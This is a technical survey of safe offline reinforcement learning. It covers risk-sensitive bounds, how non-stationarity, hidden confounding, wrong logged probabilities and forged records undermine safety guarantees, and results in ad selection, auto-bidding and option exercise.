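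Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the new policy returns 0.1 with probability 5%, 0.3 with probability 5% and 0.6 otherwise. With q = 0.1 and η = 0.3, the mean capped return is 0.29 and the formula gives (0.29 − 0.27)/0.1 = 0.2, the exact CVaR. If the test set only supports a lower bound of 0.285 on the mean capped return, the lower bound on CVaR falls to 0.15, and with a bound of 0.27 it falls to zero. Dividing by q multiplies any error in the mean capped return by ten, so a test of the worst tenth of returns needs far more data than a test of the average.

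The analyst needs an upper bound on the variance, which capping can't provide directly. If each return R lies between 0 and 1, the analyst can compute a lower bound on the mean of 1 − R² and subtract it from 1 to get an upper bound on E[R²]. Subtracting the square of a lower bound on the mean return then gives an upper bound on the variance. Suppose the true mean return is 0.60 and the true variance is 0.04. If both lower bounds are 0.02 too low, the upper bound on the variance is about 0.084, more than twice the true value.

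To compare the new policy with the baseline, the company also needs an upper bound on the baseline's CVaR. If the baseline produced the logs, the company can compute this bound from the logged returns without importance weights. It can then add the comparison as a Seldonian constraint alongside the one on average return. The allowed error probability must cover all the bounds.

#### Algorithms that handle both kinds of uncertainty

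Three offline algorithms combine risk aversion with caution about missing data during training:

- **O-RAAC** trains a network to predict the whole distribution of returns and maximises a risk measure of that distribution, such as CVaR. It keeps the policy's actions close to those in the logs.
- **CODAC** also predicts the distribution, and lowers the predicted returns of actions that the logs don't contain.
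- **1R2R** trains several simulators on the logs. During planning it draws possible next states from all of them and gives extra probability to the bad ones. An action scores poorly if the simulators disagree about it or if its results really are erratic.

The single adjustment in 1R2R is simple, but the company can't tell from an action's low score whether more data would help. 1R2R also applies the adjustment at every step, so it can exaggerate the risk of long trajectories, as nested CVaR does.

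Like the deep algorithms described earlier, these three don't return a bound that a manager could compare with the baseline, so a company would still have to test their policies on held-out data. With 5,000 test trajectories and q = 0.01, only about 50 would fall in the tail, even if the new policy had generated all 5,000.

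## Which failed assumptions make a guarantee void?

A harmful policy can pass a held-out test even when the calculation is correct. The tests described so far assume that the environment stays the same, that the logs include every factor that influenced both the decisions and their results, that the recorded action probabilities are correct, and that the records are genuine. If one of these assumptions fails, the estimate converges to the wrong value, and more data only narrows the interval around it.

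### The environment changes

Suppose the retailer has a year of logs, and the baseline's click rate was 5% in every month. A candidate policy's click rate would have been 6.6% in the first month and fallen by 0.2 percentage points a month, to 4.4% in the twelfth. Its average over the year is 5.5%, so a test with enough data accepts it, but in the thirteenth month its click rate is 4.2%.

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate if the application does not exactly fit their stationary model. They add that companies commonly retrain advertising policies every day to limit the problem.

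No method can handle arbitrary change, because past data would then provide no information about the future. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) first considers a limit on how far the transition probabilities can move between episodes. If they move by at most ε in L1 distance and the rewards stay fixed, a policy's performance changes by at most γR_max ε/(1 − γ)² per episode. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.09 per episode, so after about 220 episodes the permitted change exceeds the range of returns.

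They therefore assume instead that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend. Their method, SPIN, forecasts performance and tests the forecast:

1. Use importance weights to estimate what the candidate would have earned in each past episode.
2. Fit a curve through these estimates and extend it to the future episode.
3. Flip the signs of the curve's errors at random, refit it, and repeat many times to see how much the forecast varies.
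4. Adopt the candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast exceeds the upper bound on the baseline's, with half of δ allowed for each bound.

In the retailer's case, a straight line fitted to the monthly estimates gives the right forecast of 4.2%. But with twelve equally noisy estimates, the forecast for the thirteenth month has about 2.1 times the standard error of the yearly average, and matching the average's precision takes about 4.5 times as much data.

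Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which users' interests changed with the seasons. The allowed rate of unsafe updates was 5%.

| Speed of change | Unsafe updates, ordinary test | Unsafe updates, SPIN | Gain, ordinary test | Gain, SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
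| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The ordinary test was least safe when change was slow. Faster change made the estimates noisier, so the test reached the confidence needed to replace the old policy less often. SPIN's error rate slightly exceeded 5% at the two higher speeds, and its proof holds only in the limit of infinitely many episodes.

SPIN also doesn't protect against sudden jumps, such as a competitor's launch, or against change that the policy itself causes, such as visitors growing tired of an advertisement. Thomas and several co-authors studied the second problem in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-stationary Environments* (2022).

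### The decisions used information that nobody recorded

Imagine a hospital whose doctors can see how frail a patient is but do not write it down. Half the patients are frail.

| Patients | Chance of getting the treatment | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Frail | 20% | 45% | 50% |

The treatment lowers every patient's chance of survival by five percentage points. In the logs, half of all patients received it, but 77% of those survived, compared with 58% of the others. An analyst using importance weights would estimate that treating everyone gives 77% survival, against 67.5% under the doctors' current practice. With 10,000 held-out patients, the lower bound would be about 75%, and the policy would pass easily even though its true survival rate is 65%.

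Frailty here is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that affects both the decision and the result. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, describe a similar real case. An observational study linked hormone replacement therapy to 40–50% less coronary heart disease, but in the parallel randomised trial, researchers stopped the treatment early because heart disease had become dangerously more common among the women receiving it. One proposed explanation is that women who chose the therapy also had healthier habits.

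#### Sensitivity bounds

The logs can't show how strong the hidden confounding is, so the analyst has to assume a limit. Kallus and Zhou use a number Γ ≥ 1. If the records imply certain odds of treatment for a patient, the true odds may be up to Γ times higher or lower. For a recorded probability e, the correct importance weight then lies somewhere between

1 + (1/e − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/e − 1)

In the hospital, e = 0.5 and the true Γ is 4, so the weights lie between 1.25 and 5. The worst case gives the lowest weight to every treated patient who survived and the highest to every treated patient who died. Dividing by the total weight gives the lowest possible survival rate under the new policy, 0.77/(0.77 + 0.23Γ).

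| Γ | Lowest survival rate if everyone is treated |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 77% |
| 1.5 | 69% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 4 | 46% |

The policy stops passing when Γ reaches about 1.6, so an analyst who thought 1.5 was generous would still approve it. Kallus and Zhou prove that their method does no worse than a chosen baseline, apart from sampling error, but only if Γ is large enough to cover the real confounding.

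Their method maximises the worst-case gain over the baseline, as the joint comparison in a simulator does, so the hospital misses real improvements if Γ is set high. If the analyst believes that hidden factors affect only exceptional patients, she can also limit the total error in the weights, which makes the method less conservative.

To choose Γ, the analyst can leave out a recorded variable such as age, see how much the estimated treatment odds change, and ask whether anything unrecorded could matter as much. Even so, *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* described the choice as unresolved in 2025. When the range is too wide to support a decision, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends collecting new data that resolve the confounding. It also describes methods that use recorded proxies for the hidden variable, but these methods need structural assumptions of their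 own.

#### Confounding over many decisions

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, show how quickly the problem grows. In their example, the outcome is good for half of all cases and bad for the rest, whatever anyone does. At each step, the decision-maker picks action 1 with probability 59% if the hidden outcome is good and 41% if it is bad. These figures correspond to Γ = 2, where Γ now limits the ratio of odds between two cases with the same record. (The two definitions of Γ are not interchangeable. In the hospital, this one would give 16 instead of 4.)

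A policy that always takes action 1 has a true success rate of 50%. With Γ = 2 and one decision, off-policy evaluation estimates this rate at 59%, even with unlimited data. With T decisions, good outcomes outnumber bad ones by Γ^(T/2) to 1 among the cases that match the policy. For T = 10, the ratio is 32 to 1 and the estimate rises to 97%.

The simplest correction divides every positive return by Γ for each confounded decision. With ten such decisions and Γ = 2, it would divide the estimate by 1,024, and the resulting bound would be valid but too loose to be useful.

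Namkoong and colleagues therefore develop a tighter bound for cases where only one known decision is confounded. In sepsis, for example, a doctor may decide on antibiotics using unrecorded impressions and then follow a standard protocol. In a simulation whose true Γ was 5, they could show with this bound that giving antibiotics at the start was better than withholding them, as long as Γ was assumed to be at most 5.6. With the simple bound, they could show this only up to 1.75. Estimation became difficult beyond ten steps. Also, nobody can confirm from the logs alone that the later decisions were unconfounded.

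*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives bounds for problems with no final step. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a policy against the worst environment compatible with confounded logs, which gives a lower bound on the best achievable return. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) studies one-step decisions where the policy will also run in a different setting from the one that produced the logs. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests reporting such results as a range, such as a 2–8% improvement in survival under plausible confounding, and deploying the policy only if the lower end exceeds a threshold.

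### The recorded probabilities are wrong

Small errors in the old policy's recorded probabilities compound at each step. Suppose the retailer's logs record that the old policy chose A and B with probability 0.5 each, but a software fault made A's true probability 0.505. The new policy shows A 90% of the time. Correct weights average 1, but these average 0.505 × 1.8 + 0.495 × 0.2 = 1.008 per visit. If returns don't depend on which advertisements a visitor saw, the estimate is 17% too high after 20 visits and almost five times the true value after 200. After 20 visits, a policy that is 10% worse than the baseline would appear about 6% better.

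This fault is easy to find. In two million logged decisions, the share of A would differ from 50% by about 14 standard errors. But the analyst has to check the share separately for different kinds of state, because opposite errors can cancel in the total.

If nobody recorded the action probabilities, the analyst can estimate them from the observed choices, as in SPIBB with an estimated baseline, but the exact guarantee then no longer applies. Chandak and colleagues warn that estimated probabilities can bias the test and lead to more unsafe updates. Kallus and Zhou extend their guarantee to this case by adding a term for the estimation error, which generally shrinks with more data. Namkoong and colleagues fit the probabilities on separate data, which leaves fewer trajectories for the evaluation.

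A model of the outcomes can reduce the error caused by wrong treatment probabilities. For a single decision, *Causality and Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Bannon, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives the bias of a doubly robust estimate as the average product of the errors in the treatment probabilities and the outcome model. Suppose the true treatment probability is 0.50 and the estimate is 0.55, while true survival under treatment is 80% and the model predicts 76%. The doubly robust estimate is then about 0.4 percentage points too low, compared with about 7 points for an estimate that uses importance weights alone.

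Better estimates do not remove hidden confounding. In the hospital example, the estimated treatment probability of 50% is exactly right given the records, but the conclusion is still wrong.

*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) considers logs in which the actions are hidden. Its analysis needs an additional independence assumption about the hidden action, an observed substitute for it and the next state.

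### Some of the records are false

Duplicated entries, automated clicks and deliberate tampering can all put false trajectories into a batch. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) examines deliberate tampering. The formulas for the safety tests show why a few false records can be enough to void a guarantee.

In the 20-visit example, a visitor who saw A every time has a weight of about 127,000. Suppose the new policy would earn nothing, and an attacker adds four such visitors, each with a return of 1, to a test set of 100,000. The t-test's 95% lower bound then rises from 0 to about 0.9. One forged visitor would not be enough, because a single extreme value raises the standard error along with the mean.

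Capping the weighted returns limits what each record can contribute. With a cap of 800 and 95,000 test trajectories, the attacker would need about 95 forged visitors, rather than four, to raise the truncated bound to 0.5, but that is still only 0.1% of the records. The cap also lowers the bound for good policies. The analyst has to choose the cap using clean data, because forged trajectories could make a higher one look better.

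Holding back data does not solve this problem, because the attacker can alter the test set too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the Seldonian split and test, and notes that they do not require knowing the data's distribution. But the test records must still be genuine samples from that distribution.

One defence against corrupted data in online learning is to give some learners very little data. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) uses learners at several levels, where level ℓ receives each episode with probability at most 2^(−ℓ). If 1,000 episodes are corrupt, the learner at level ten receives fewer than one of them on average. At the same sampling rate, a fixed batch of 100,000 trajectories would be reduced to about 98.

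### What would a short live trial reveal?

In a live trial, the company assigns a small random share of visitors to the new policy and compares their results with those of visitors under the baseline. This comparison needs no importance weights.

| Failure | What the trial can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change over time | changes that have already happened | later changes, and reactions that only a full launch would cause |
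| Hidden confounding | a false prediction of the policy's performance | harm that appears after the trial ends |
| Wrong action probabilities | a false prediction, though not its cause | errors too small for the trial's sample |
| False records | forgeries in the old logs | a fault or attacker that also affects the trial's records |

Random assignment is essential because frailty can influence the results again if doctors choose which patients follow the new policy. Kallus and Zhou note that even randomised trials can be confounded in practice, for instance when patients don't follow their assigned treatment.

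Comparing the trial's results with the prediction from the logs can expose a problem much sooner than comparing them with the baseline. In the hospital example, the predicted survival rate was 77% and the true rate is 65%. A trial with about 85 patients on the new policy has an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that survival is below the prediction. To have the same chance of showing that survival is below the doctors' 67.5%, the trial needs about 4,400 patients in each group.

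Even a large trial reveals little about slow change. If the retailer's new policy earns 5.3% today and loses 0.2 points a month, it would beat the 5% baseline in a two-week trial and fall below it within two months. To detect this decline, the company could keep a small random group of visitors on the old policy after launch, though it would lose whatever improvement the new policy would have brought for those visitors.

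## What have these methods achieved in advertising?

Researchers have used these methods to decide which advertisement to show a returning visitor and how much to bid for the chance to show one. The evidence on choosing advertisements comes from logs and simulators. For bidding, several platforms have also published live tests.

### Clicks per visit and clicks per visitor

Most systems that choose advertisements maximise the click rate, which is clicks divided by visits. This treats every visit as if it came from a new person. Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh argue in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees* that a site with returning visitors should use clicks divided by visitors, which they call lifetime value.

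Their example is a car maker's website. One policy offers every visitor a discount immediately, and visitors either take it or leave. A second policy shows a finance offer first, then a service deal, and only then the discount. In their illustration, half of the first policy's visitors click and nobody returns, so the click rate (clicks per visit) and the clicks per visitor are both 0.5. Under the second policy, four visitors make 17 visits and click six times, so the click rate falls to 0.35 but clicks per visitor rise to 1.5. Because the policy affects how often people come back, a company could raise its click rate by driving away visitors who seldom click.

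Theocharous and colleagues tested this on logs from two banks. The first bank's campaign had 7 offers and about 200,000 interactions, and the second's had 12 offers and 4 million interactions. On the first visit, the system assigned each person to either targeted or random offers for the rest of the campaign. The researchers trained on people who saw targeted offers and tested on people who saw random ones (about 20,000 interactions at the first bank and 250,000 at the second).

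The greedy policy predicted whether a visitor would click on this visit. The lifetime policy started from those predictions and repeatedly refitted them to the present reward plus 0.9 times the best predicted value at the next visit. A round of refitting can make the policy worse, so after each round the researchers used validation data to compute a lower bound on the policy's performance. They kept the best policy and computed its final bound on separate test data.

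Both policies showed their preferred offer 90% of the time. If the random strategy chose equally among seven offers, each visit with the preferred offer had a weight of 6.3, and a trajectory of three such visits had a weight of 250. But only about 5% of visits were return visits, so few trajectories were that long.

On both datasets, the greedy policy had the higher bounds for clicks per visit, and the lifetime policy had the higher bounds for clicks per visitor. These results, from real visitors' data, support the distinction. But both comparisons are between lower bounds, so they do not prove that either policy is better. Neither policy was deployed in the study.

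### The Adobe simulations

In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas and colleagues applied their truncated bound to a problem with longer trajectories. They used logs from a Fortune 50 company's website to fit a simulator of its visitors. The simulator generated all the trajectories in the experiment, and the step they call deployment also took place inside it.

Each simulated visitor made 20 visits. At each visit, the policy took 31 numbers describing the visitor as input and chose between two classes of advertisement. Each click gave an undiscounted reward of 1. A policy that chose at random got a click on 0.38% of visits, so most 20-visit trajectories contained no reward.

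The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086, a gain of 12%. The researchers knew these values because they ran each policy on a million simulated visitors. From the old policy's data alone, they could guarantee much less:

| Trajectories | Policy that produced them | 95% lower bound for the new policy | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | old | 0.077 | 0.7% |
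| 5 million | old | 0.0803 | 5.0% |
| 6 million | old (5 million) and new (1 million) | 0.081 | 5.9% |

(The paper prints the last bound as 0.81, evidently a misprint, since the new policy's true value is 0.086.)

Thomas and colleagues thought that a guaranteed gain of 0.7% might not justify the cost of switching, so they generated three million more trajectories before they "deployed" the new policy. A company could also use the bound to decide whether to collect more data before switching, but the chance that at least one of the three calculations is wrong could be as high as 15%.

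The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so two million people might arrive in about a week. But each trajectory has 20 visits, so if people came once a week, the company would wait more than four months for complete trajectories, and its customers might change in the meantime.

In the experiment, the bound was tight enough to use on a 20-step problem with rare clicks. Because every visitor was simulated, the result does not establish that the new policy would have raised clicks on the real website.

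In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues repeated the exercise with data from a different company, in the Fortune 20, and let Daedalus2 search for its own candidates. In ten trials with δ = 0.05, it never accepted a policy worse than the baseline. This is weak evidence about the error rate, since a method that failed 26% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all ten trials. More encouragingly, Daedalus2 found improvements within about 3,000 trajectories even with the exact bound, probably because it could search for gains much larger than 12%, which take less data to confirm.

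### Bidding under a budget

Before a platform shows an advertisement, it usually holds an auction among advertisers. Advertisers cannot assess thousands of auctions a second, so platforms provide automated agents that bid on their behalf.

Mou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*, describe the standard model. The winner of an auction pays the highest competing bid, called the market price. If showing the advertisement to a particular person is worth v to the advertiser, the best bid is a × v, with the same multiplier a for every opportunity. Nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, so the agent resets it at regular intervals. This gives a decision problem with four parts:

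- the state, which includes the time and how much of the budget the agent has spent;
- the action, which is the multiplier for the next interval;
- the reward, which is the total value of the opportunities won;
- the constraint, which is that total spending must not exceed the budget B.

The system stops bidding when the money runs out, so the agent cannot exceed the budget, but it can still spend the money badly. Suppose the budget is $4 and two opportunities each have a market price of $3. The one in the morning is worth $4 and the one in the evening is worth $6. With a = 0.75, the agent bids $3 in the morning, wins, and cannot afford the better opportunity in the evening. With a = 0.5, it bids $2 in the morning and loses, then bids $3 in the evening and wins.

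#### Treating overspending as a risk

Fan and Delage (2022), in *Risk-Aware Bid Optimization for Online Display Advertisement*, fix a bidding rule in advance for a batch of 10,000 opportunities. Their risk-neutral rule only has to keep expected spending within the budget. The risk-averse rule applies the entropic risk measure to spending:

(1/α) ln E[ exp( α × average spending per opportunity ) ] ≤ B

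Here B is the budget per opportunity, and a larger α gives more weight to batches where spending is high. Fan and Delage assume that opportunities are independent and that market prices for each type of opportunity follow a normal distribution. The condition on the whole batch then reduces to a condition on a single opportunity, which gives an explicit formula for the bid.

They tested both rules by replaying the logs of one Chinese online retailer. The table gives the budget per opportunity as a fraction of the average market price, and the average profit per batch in thousands.

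| Budget | Profit, risk-averse | Profit, risk-neutral | Ran out of money, risk-averse | Ran out of money, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 193 | 170 | 0% | 100% |
| 1/4 | 261 | 95 | 13% | 100% |
| 1/8 | 156 | 52 | 0% | 100% |
| 1/16 | 50 | 76 | 0% | 100% |
| 1/32 | 21 | 86 | 0% | 100% |
| 1/64 | 22 | 86 | 3% | 100% |

Risk aversion raised profit when the budget was large but reduced it sharply when the budget was small. At a budget of 1/32, the risk-averse rule spent only a third of its money because it bid too little to win the valuable opportunities.

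The risk-neutral rule ran out of money in every batch, but it should have done so in only roughly half of them if the spending forecasts had been right. The model therefore seems to have underestimated spending, and some of the benefit of risk aversion probably came from offsetting that error. The profit figures are also noisy, because the test data made up only about 30 batches and, at the 1/32 budget, the two rules won about 10 and 38 clicks in total.

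### Why simulators mislead here

A replay or simulator cannot easily show how a live auction would respond to different bids. In *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (2022), Mou, Huo and colleagues scored ten bidding policies in a simulator built from Alibaba's logs, then tested all ten live.

| Rank in the simulator | Change in the live test |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5% |
| 2 | +3.1% |
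| 3 | −3.2% |
| 4 | +1.2% |
| 5 | +4.3% |
| 6 | +4.3% |
| 7 | +4.4% |
| 8 | −1.5% |
| 9 | +3.6% |
| 10 | +3.8% |

The simulator's top four policies averaged −0.35% in the live tests, while its bottom four averaged +2.6%. The correlation between the simulated and live rankings was about −0.5. With only ten policies this could be chance, but the simulator was not a reliable way to pick a bidder.

The paper gives two main reasons. First, the simulator had data only from the second stage of Alibaba's auction, after the first stage had used rough estimates to cut about a million candidate advertisers to about a hundred. Second, the simulator kept market prices fixed, although real prices depend on what the other advertisers bid.

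More logs would not correct either fault. Nor would the L1 error bound used in robust control, because it covers only sampling error.

### Learning close to the current bidder

A platform that does not trust its simulator can experiment on live auctions or learn from its current agent's logs. In practice, both approaches keep the new policy close to the old one.

Mou and colleagues chose live experiments in 2022. Their exploration policy picks bids within a distance ξ of the current policy's bid for ΔT consecutive steps, and follows the current policy the rest of the time. They prove that, under assumptions about how quickly results change with the bid, the expected loss per campaign is at most

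ξ · L · ΔT · γ^(t₁)

where L is the most that future value can change per unit of bid, and t₁ is the step at which exploration starts. With L = 2, ten exploratory steps, no discounting and a permitted loss of 1, bids can move by 0.05. CLUCB takes larger risks after it has saved up enough reward, whereas this limit applies to every campaign. It depends on L, which the platform has to estimate.

At Meta, Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 5% to the existing agent's bids on a small percentage of traffic. They chose this because they considered it unsafe to let a half-trained agent bid on even a small share of traffic, since a slightly worse policy could lose millions of dollars within hours. The noise lowered performance by about 0.5%, which was close to the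 most they could accept for two weeks.

The resulting logs covered about 200,000 campaigns and 1.2 billion bidding decisions. The researchers trained neural networks on them with conservative Q-learning (CQL), then discarded the networks and deployed only new values for the about two dozen parameters in Meta's existing bidding formula.

Korenkevych and colleagues used a simulator to decide how strong CQL's penalty on unfamiliar bids should be. Performance changed abruptly during training when the penalty was weak, and the policy barely changed when it was strong. An intermediate value gave a steady gain of more than 0.5%, so they used it for the real system. They acknowledge that the approach's gains are limited because the new policy has to fit the old formula and offline learning is reliable only if the policy stays close to where it started.

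*HOBA* (2026) similarly criticises bidders trained on logs, saying that they fail to generalise when market conditions differ from the data. It proposes training a pool of varied bidders offline and learning online only which of them to use. This rules out bids that no trained bidder would make, but it alone does not limit losses relative to the baseline, because every bidder in the pool could do badly in a new market.

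### What the live tests found

Meta ran two week-long live tests, each with about 50 billion impressions (showings of an advertisement). In the first, the new parameters raised the main performance measure by 0.17% (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.3%). The second test, run after launch, compared the new parameters with the old ones again, and the gain was 0.16% (interval 0.03% to 0.27%). These gains are about a third of those in the simulator, though the simulator and the live tests used different measures of performance.

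Small gains can still make up for the losses from exploration. If the noise affected 5% of traffic for two weeks, a 0.17% gain on all traffic would recover those losses in about two days.

The more ambitious 2025 method of Mou and colleagues, tested on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, uses one neural network, the planner, to plan an advertiser's spending over the day and another model to turn the plan into bids. A third network, the evaluator, predicts the sales from each plan. The planner searches for plans with high predicted sales, subject to two constraints. It must still be able to reproduce the logged plans, and its output may change only gradually as the platform raises its sales target. Both constraints keep new plans close to good ones in the logs, where the evaluator is most accurate.

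Mou and colleagues tested the method against four earlier learned bidders, in trials with 6,000 advertisers over 19 days. Sales rose by 3.0% to 3.4%, while spending changed by less than 2%. In shorter tests, adding the first constraint raised sales by 1.1% and adding the second raised them by 1.8%, so caution seems to have improved the average result. The tables give no confidence intervals.

The paper proves a limit on how far the new policy can fall short of the best one, but the limit is too loose to support a gain of 3%. One of its terms is twice the evaluator's average error on the logs. By the paper's definitions, that error was 1.0 times the advertiser's budget, so this term alone allows a shortfall in sales of twice the budget. For comparison, the new bidder earned about 5.4 in sales for each unit spent in its test against the strongest rival. The limit also doesn't compare the new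 policy with the baseline.

*PlatformBid* (2026) reports a 13-day test on the Chinese live-streaming platform Kuaishou, where a bidder called BidFlow replaced a heavily tuned production model. *TUGB* (2026) reports results for a bidder trained on search advertising logs from JD, another Chinese platform. Both papers measure "cost", the amount advertisers spend, which is the platform's revenue, and "target cost", the value of the conversions at the advertisers' target prices.

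| Platform | Main gains | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | performance +0.17% and +0.16% | 95% intervals from the live tests |
| Taobao | sales +3.0% to +3.4% | no intervals; a loose theoretical limit |
| Kuaishou | cost +0.30%, target cost +0.68% | no intervals with the results |
| JD | cost +2.32%, target cost +3.57% | no intervals with the results |

The evidence for all four comes from live comparisons, not from lower bounds that the platforms computed from logs before the tests. Only Meta's results include a margin of error, though Kuaishou's gains are small enough that a margin of error would matter there too.

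The baseline's "performance" can also mean different things to the platform and its customers. On JD overall, target cost rose by more than spending, so advertisers paid about 1.2% less for the same value of conversions. For advertisers with medium budgets, spending rose by 3.55% and target cost by 3.22%, so they paid about 0.3% more.

### Why the final check is still a live test

Platforms have adopted the cautious learning rules, including pessimism about unfamiliar actions and limits on how much a policy may change. They also deliberately add noise so that the logs contain some variety. The guarantees are much harder to use for bidding than for choosing advertisements, mainly because bidding involves longer trajectories.

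Meta's logs contain about 6,000 decisions per campaign. If a new policy bid 1% higher than the old one, with the same 5% noise, each decision would multiply the average squared importance weight by about 1.04. Over 6,000 decisions, the average would grow to about 10¹⁰⁴, so no log could be large enough for the truncated bound to work. The bank campaigns were easier because most visitors came only once.

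Estimates that use a fitted model avoid these weights but depend on the model's accuracy. On Taobao, the evaluator ranked pairs of unfamiliar plans correctly about 75% of the time, which is useful for training but far too imprecise to confirm a 3% gain. Mou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that bidding had no accurate offline evaluation method, and Korenkevych and colleagues said they could evaluate their agent only with live tests.

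Advertisers also compete with one another, which violates the assumption that trajectories are independent. When one campaign wins an auction, another loses it, so a bidder that does well on 1% of traffic may do worse once every campaign uses it. Kuaishou reduced this problem by running the two bidders in isolated environments, each with a third of the traffic. Meta's second test addressed it more directly, because it compared the old and new parameters when most campaigns were already using the new ones.

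## What have these methods achieved in finance and energy trading?

A small investor who sells 100 shares will almost certainly not change the share price, so an analyst can run any policy through recorded prices and see what it would have earned, without importance weights. Advertising platforms can't use their logs this way, because the logs don't show how a visitor who saw one advertisement would have reacted to another. Economists call prices that don't depend on the trader's actions exogenous, and *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) studies decision problems with this feature.

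The drawback is that a share has only one price history, whereas the retailer's logs hold 100,000 visitors who behave more or less independently. The early part of that history may reflect market conditions that no longer exist. Replay also fails for anyone who trades enough to move the price.

### When to exercise an option

An American put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, the strike, on any day up to an expiry date. If the strike is $100 and the share trades at $90, exercising the option earns $10. Deciding when to exercise is a stopping problem. The state is the share price and the date. The two actions are to wait, which earns nothing yet, and to exercise, which pays the strike minus the share price and ends the problem.

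Suppose the share starts at $100, the option lasts two months, and each month the price rises 10% with probability 0.45 or falls 10% with probability 0.55. The monthly discount factor is 0.99. After two months the share is worth $121, $99 or $81, so the option pays $0, $1 or $19. The owner works backwards from there:

| Price after one month | Exercise now | Average value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
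| $110 | $0 | 0.99 × 0.55 × $1 = $0.54 |
| $90 | $10 | 0.99 × (0.45 × $1 + 0.55 × $19) = $10.79 |

Waiting is better at both prices, and the option is worth about $6.12 at the start. The owner cannot fill in such a table for hundreds of days and a continuous range of prices, so the value of waiting has to be estimated from examples.

*Learning Exercise Policies for American Options* (Li, Szepesvari and Schuurmans, 2009) compared three ways of learning when to exercise an American option. Least-squares policy iteration (LSPI) and fitted Q-iteration (FQI) come from reinforcement learning, and each fits one formula with seven weights to all the dates together. The third, the Longstaff–Schwartz method, is standard in finance. It works backwards from expiry and fits a separate formula for each day, which takes about 1,000 weights for a one-year option.

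The data are daily prices of the 30 Dow Jones companies from 2002 to 2006, with the earlier years used for training and the later ones for testing. The table gives the average payoff per option for policies trained directly on the recorded prices.

| Length of option | LSPI | FQI | Longstaff–Schwartz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.34 | 1.33 | 0.72 |
| Six months | 1.74 | 1.80 | 0.89 |
| One year | 1.68 | 2.02 | 0.86 |

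The learned policies earned about twice as much. The difference was highly significant in a t-test, but that test assumes independent observations. These are far from independent, so they contain far less information than their number suggests. To get enough price paths, Li and colleagues moved a window forward one day at a time, so neighbouring one-year paths share 251 of their 252 prices. The 250 one-year test paths span 501 trading days, too few for two non-overlapping years. All 30 companies also went through the same two years of the same market.

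The simulated results raise another doubt about the comparison with Longstaff–Schwartz. When prices followed geometric Brownian motion, the textbook model with constant volatility, the learned policies beat Longstaff–Schwartz by less than 2%. When volatility varied over time, Longstaff–Schwartz earned about 40% as much as the other methods. Li and colleagues suggest that its many weights need more data than were available. This is plausible for the recorded prices but doesn't explain the simulated result, where every method had 50,000 training paths. Their version of Longstaff–Schwartz also fits each day's formula to the next day's predicted value, whereas the original uses the actual payoffs along each path, so they may not have tested the method that traders use.

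The ranking itself has some independent support from *Optimal Stopping via Randomized Neural Networks* (2021), which found on simulated prices that the reinforcement learning methods usually beat backward induction when the price process is Markov. It offers a similar explanation: with N exercise dates, the learning methods train 1/N as many parameters on N times as much data.

#### A theorem that permits any loss

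Li and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the LSPI policy can fall short of the best one. The bound is favourable in one respect, because its concentrability coefficient, which can be enormous in other offline problems, is at most 1 for option exercise. The recorded prices cover every policy, since exercising early only means ignoring the rest of the path.

The rest of the bound undoes this advantage because it multiplies all the errors by 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is about 140 million with daily steps and a 3% annual interest rate. One of these errors comes from stopping the algorithm after M rounds and equals γ^(M/2) times the option's largest possible payoff. After 15 rounds it has shrunk by less than 0.1%, so the bound allows a shortfall of about 140 million times that payoff. The proof also assumes that the price paths are independent, but the overlapping windows make them dependent.

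### Exercising when the price model is uncertain

In the two-month example, the owner took the 0.45 probability of a rise as given. If she had estimated it from 100 past months with 45 rises, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.55. A rise is bad for the owner of a put, so the worst case is 0.55. At that probability, waiting at $90 is worth $9.01, so a robust policy exercises for $10.

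This caution lowers the option's average value from $6.12 to $5.69 if the true probability was 0.45, and raises it from $4.26 to $4.70 if the true probability was 0.55. In both cases the payoff is steadier, because the robust policy replaces a gamble between $1 and $19 with a certain $10.

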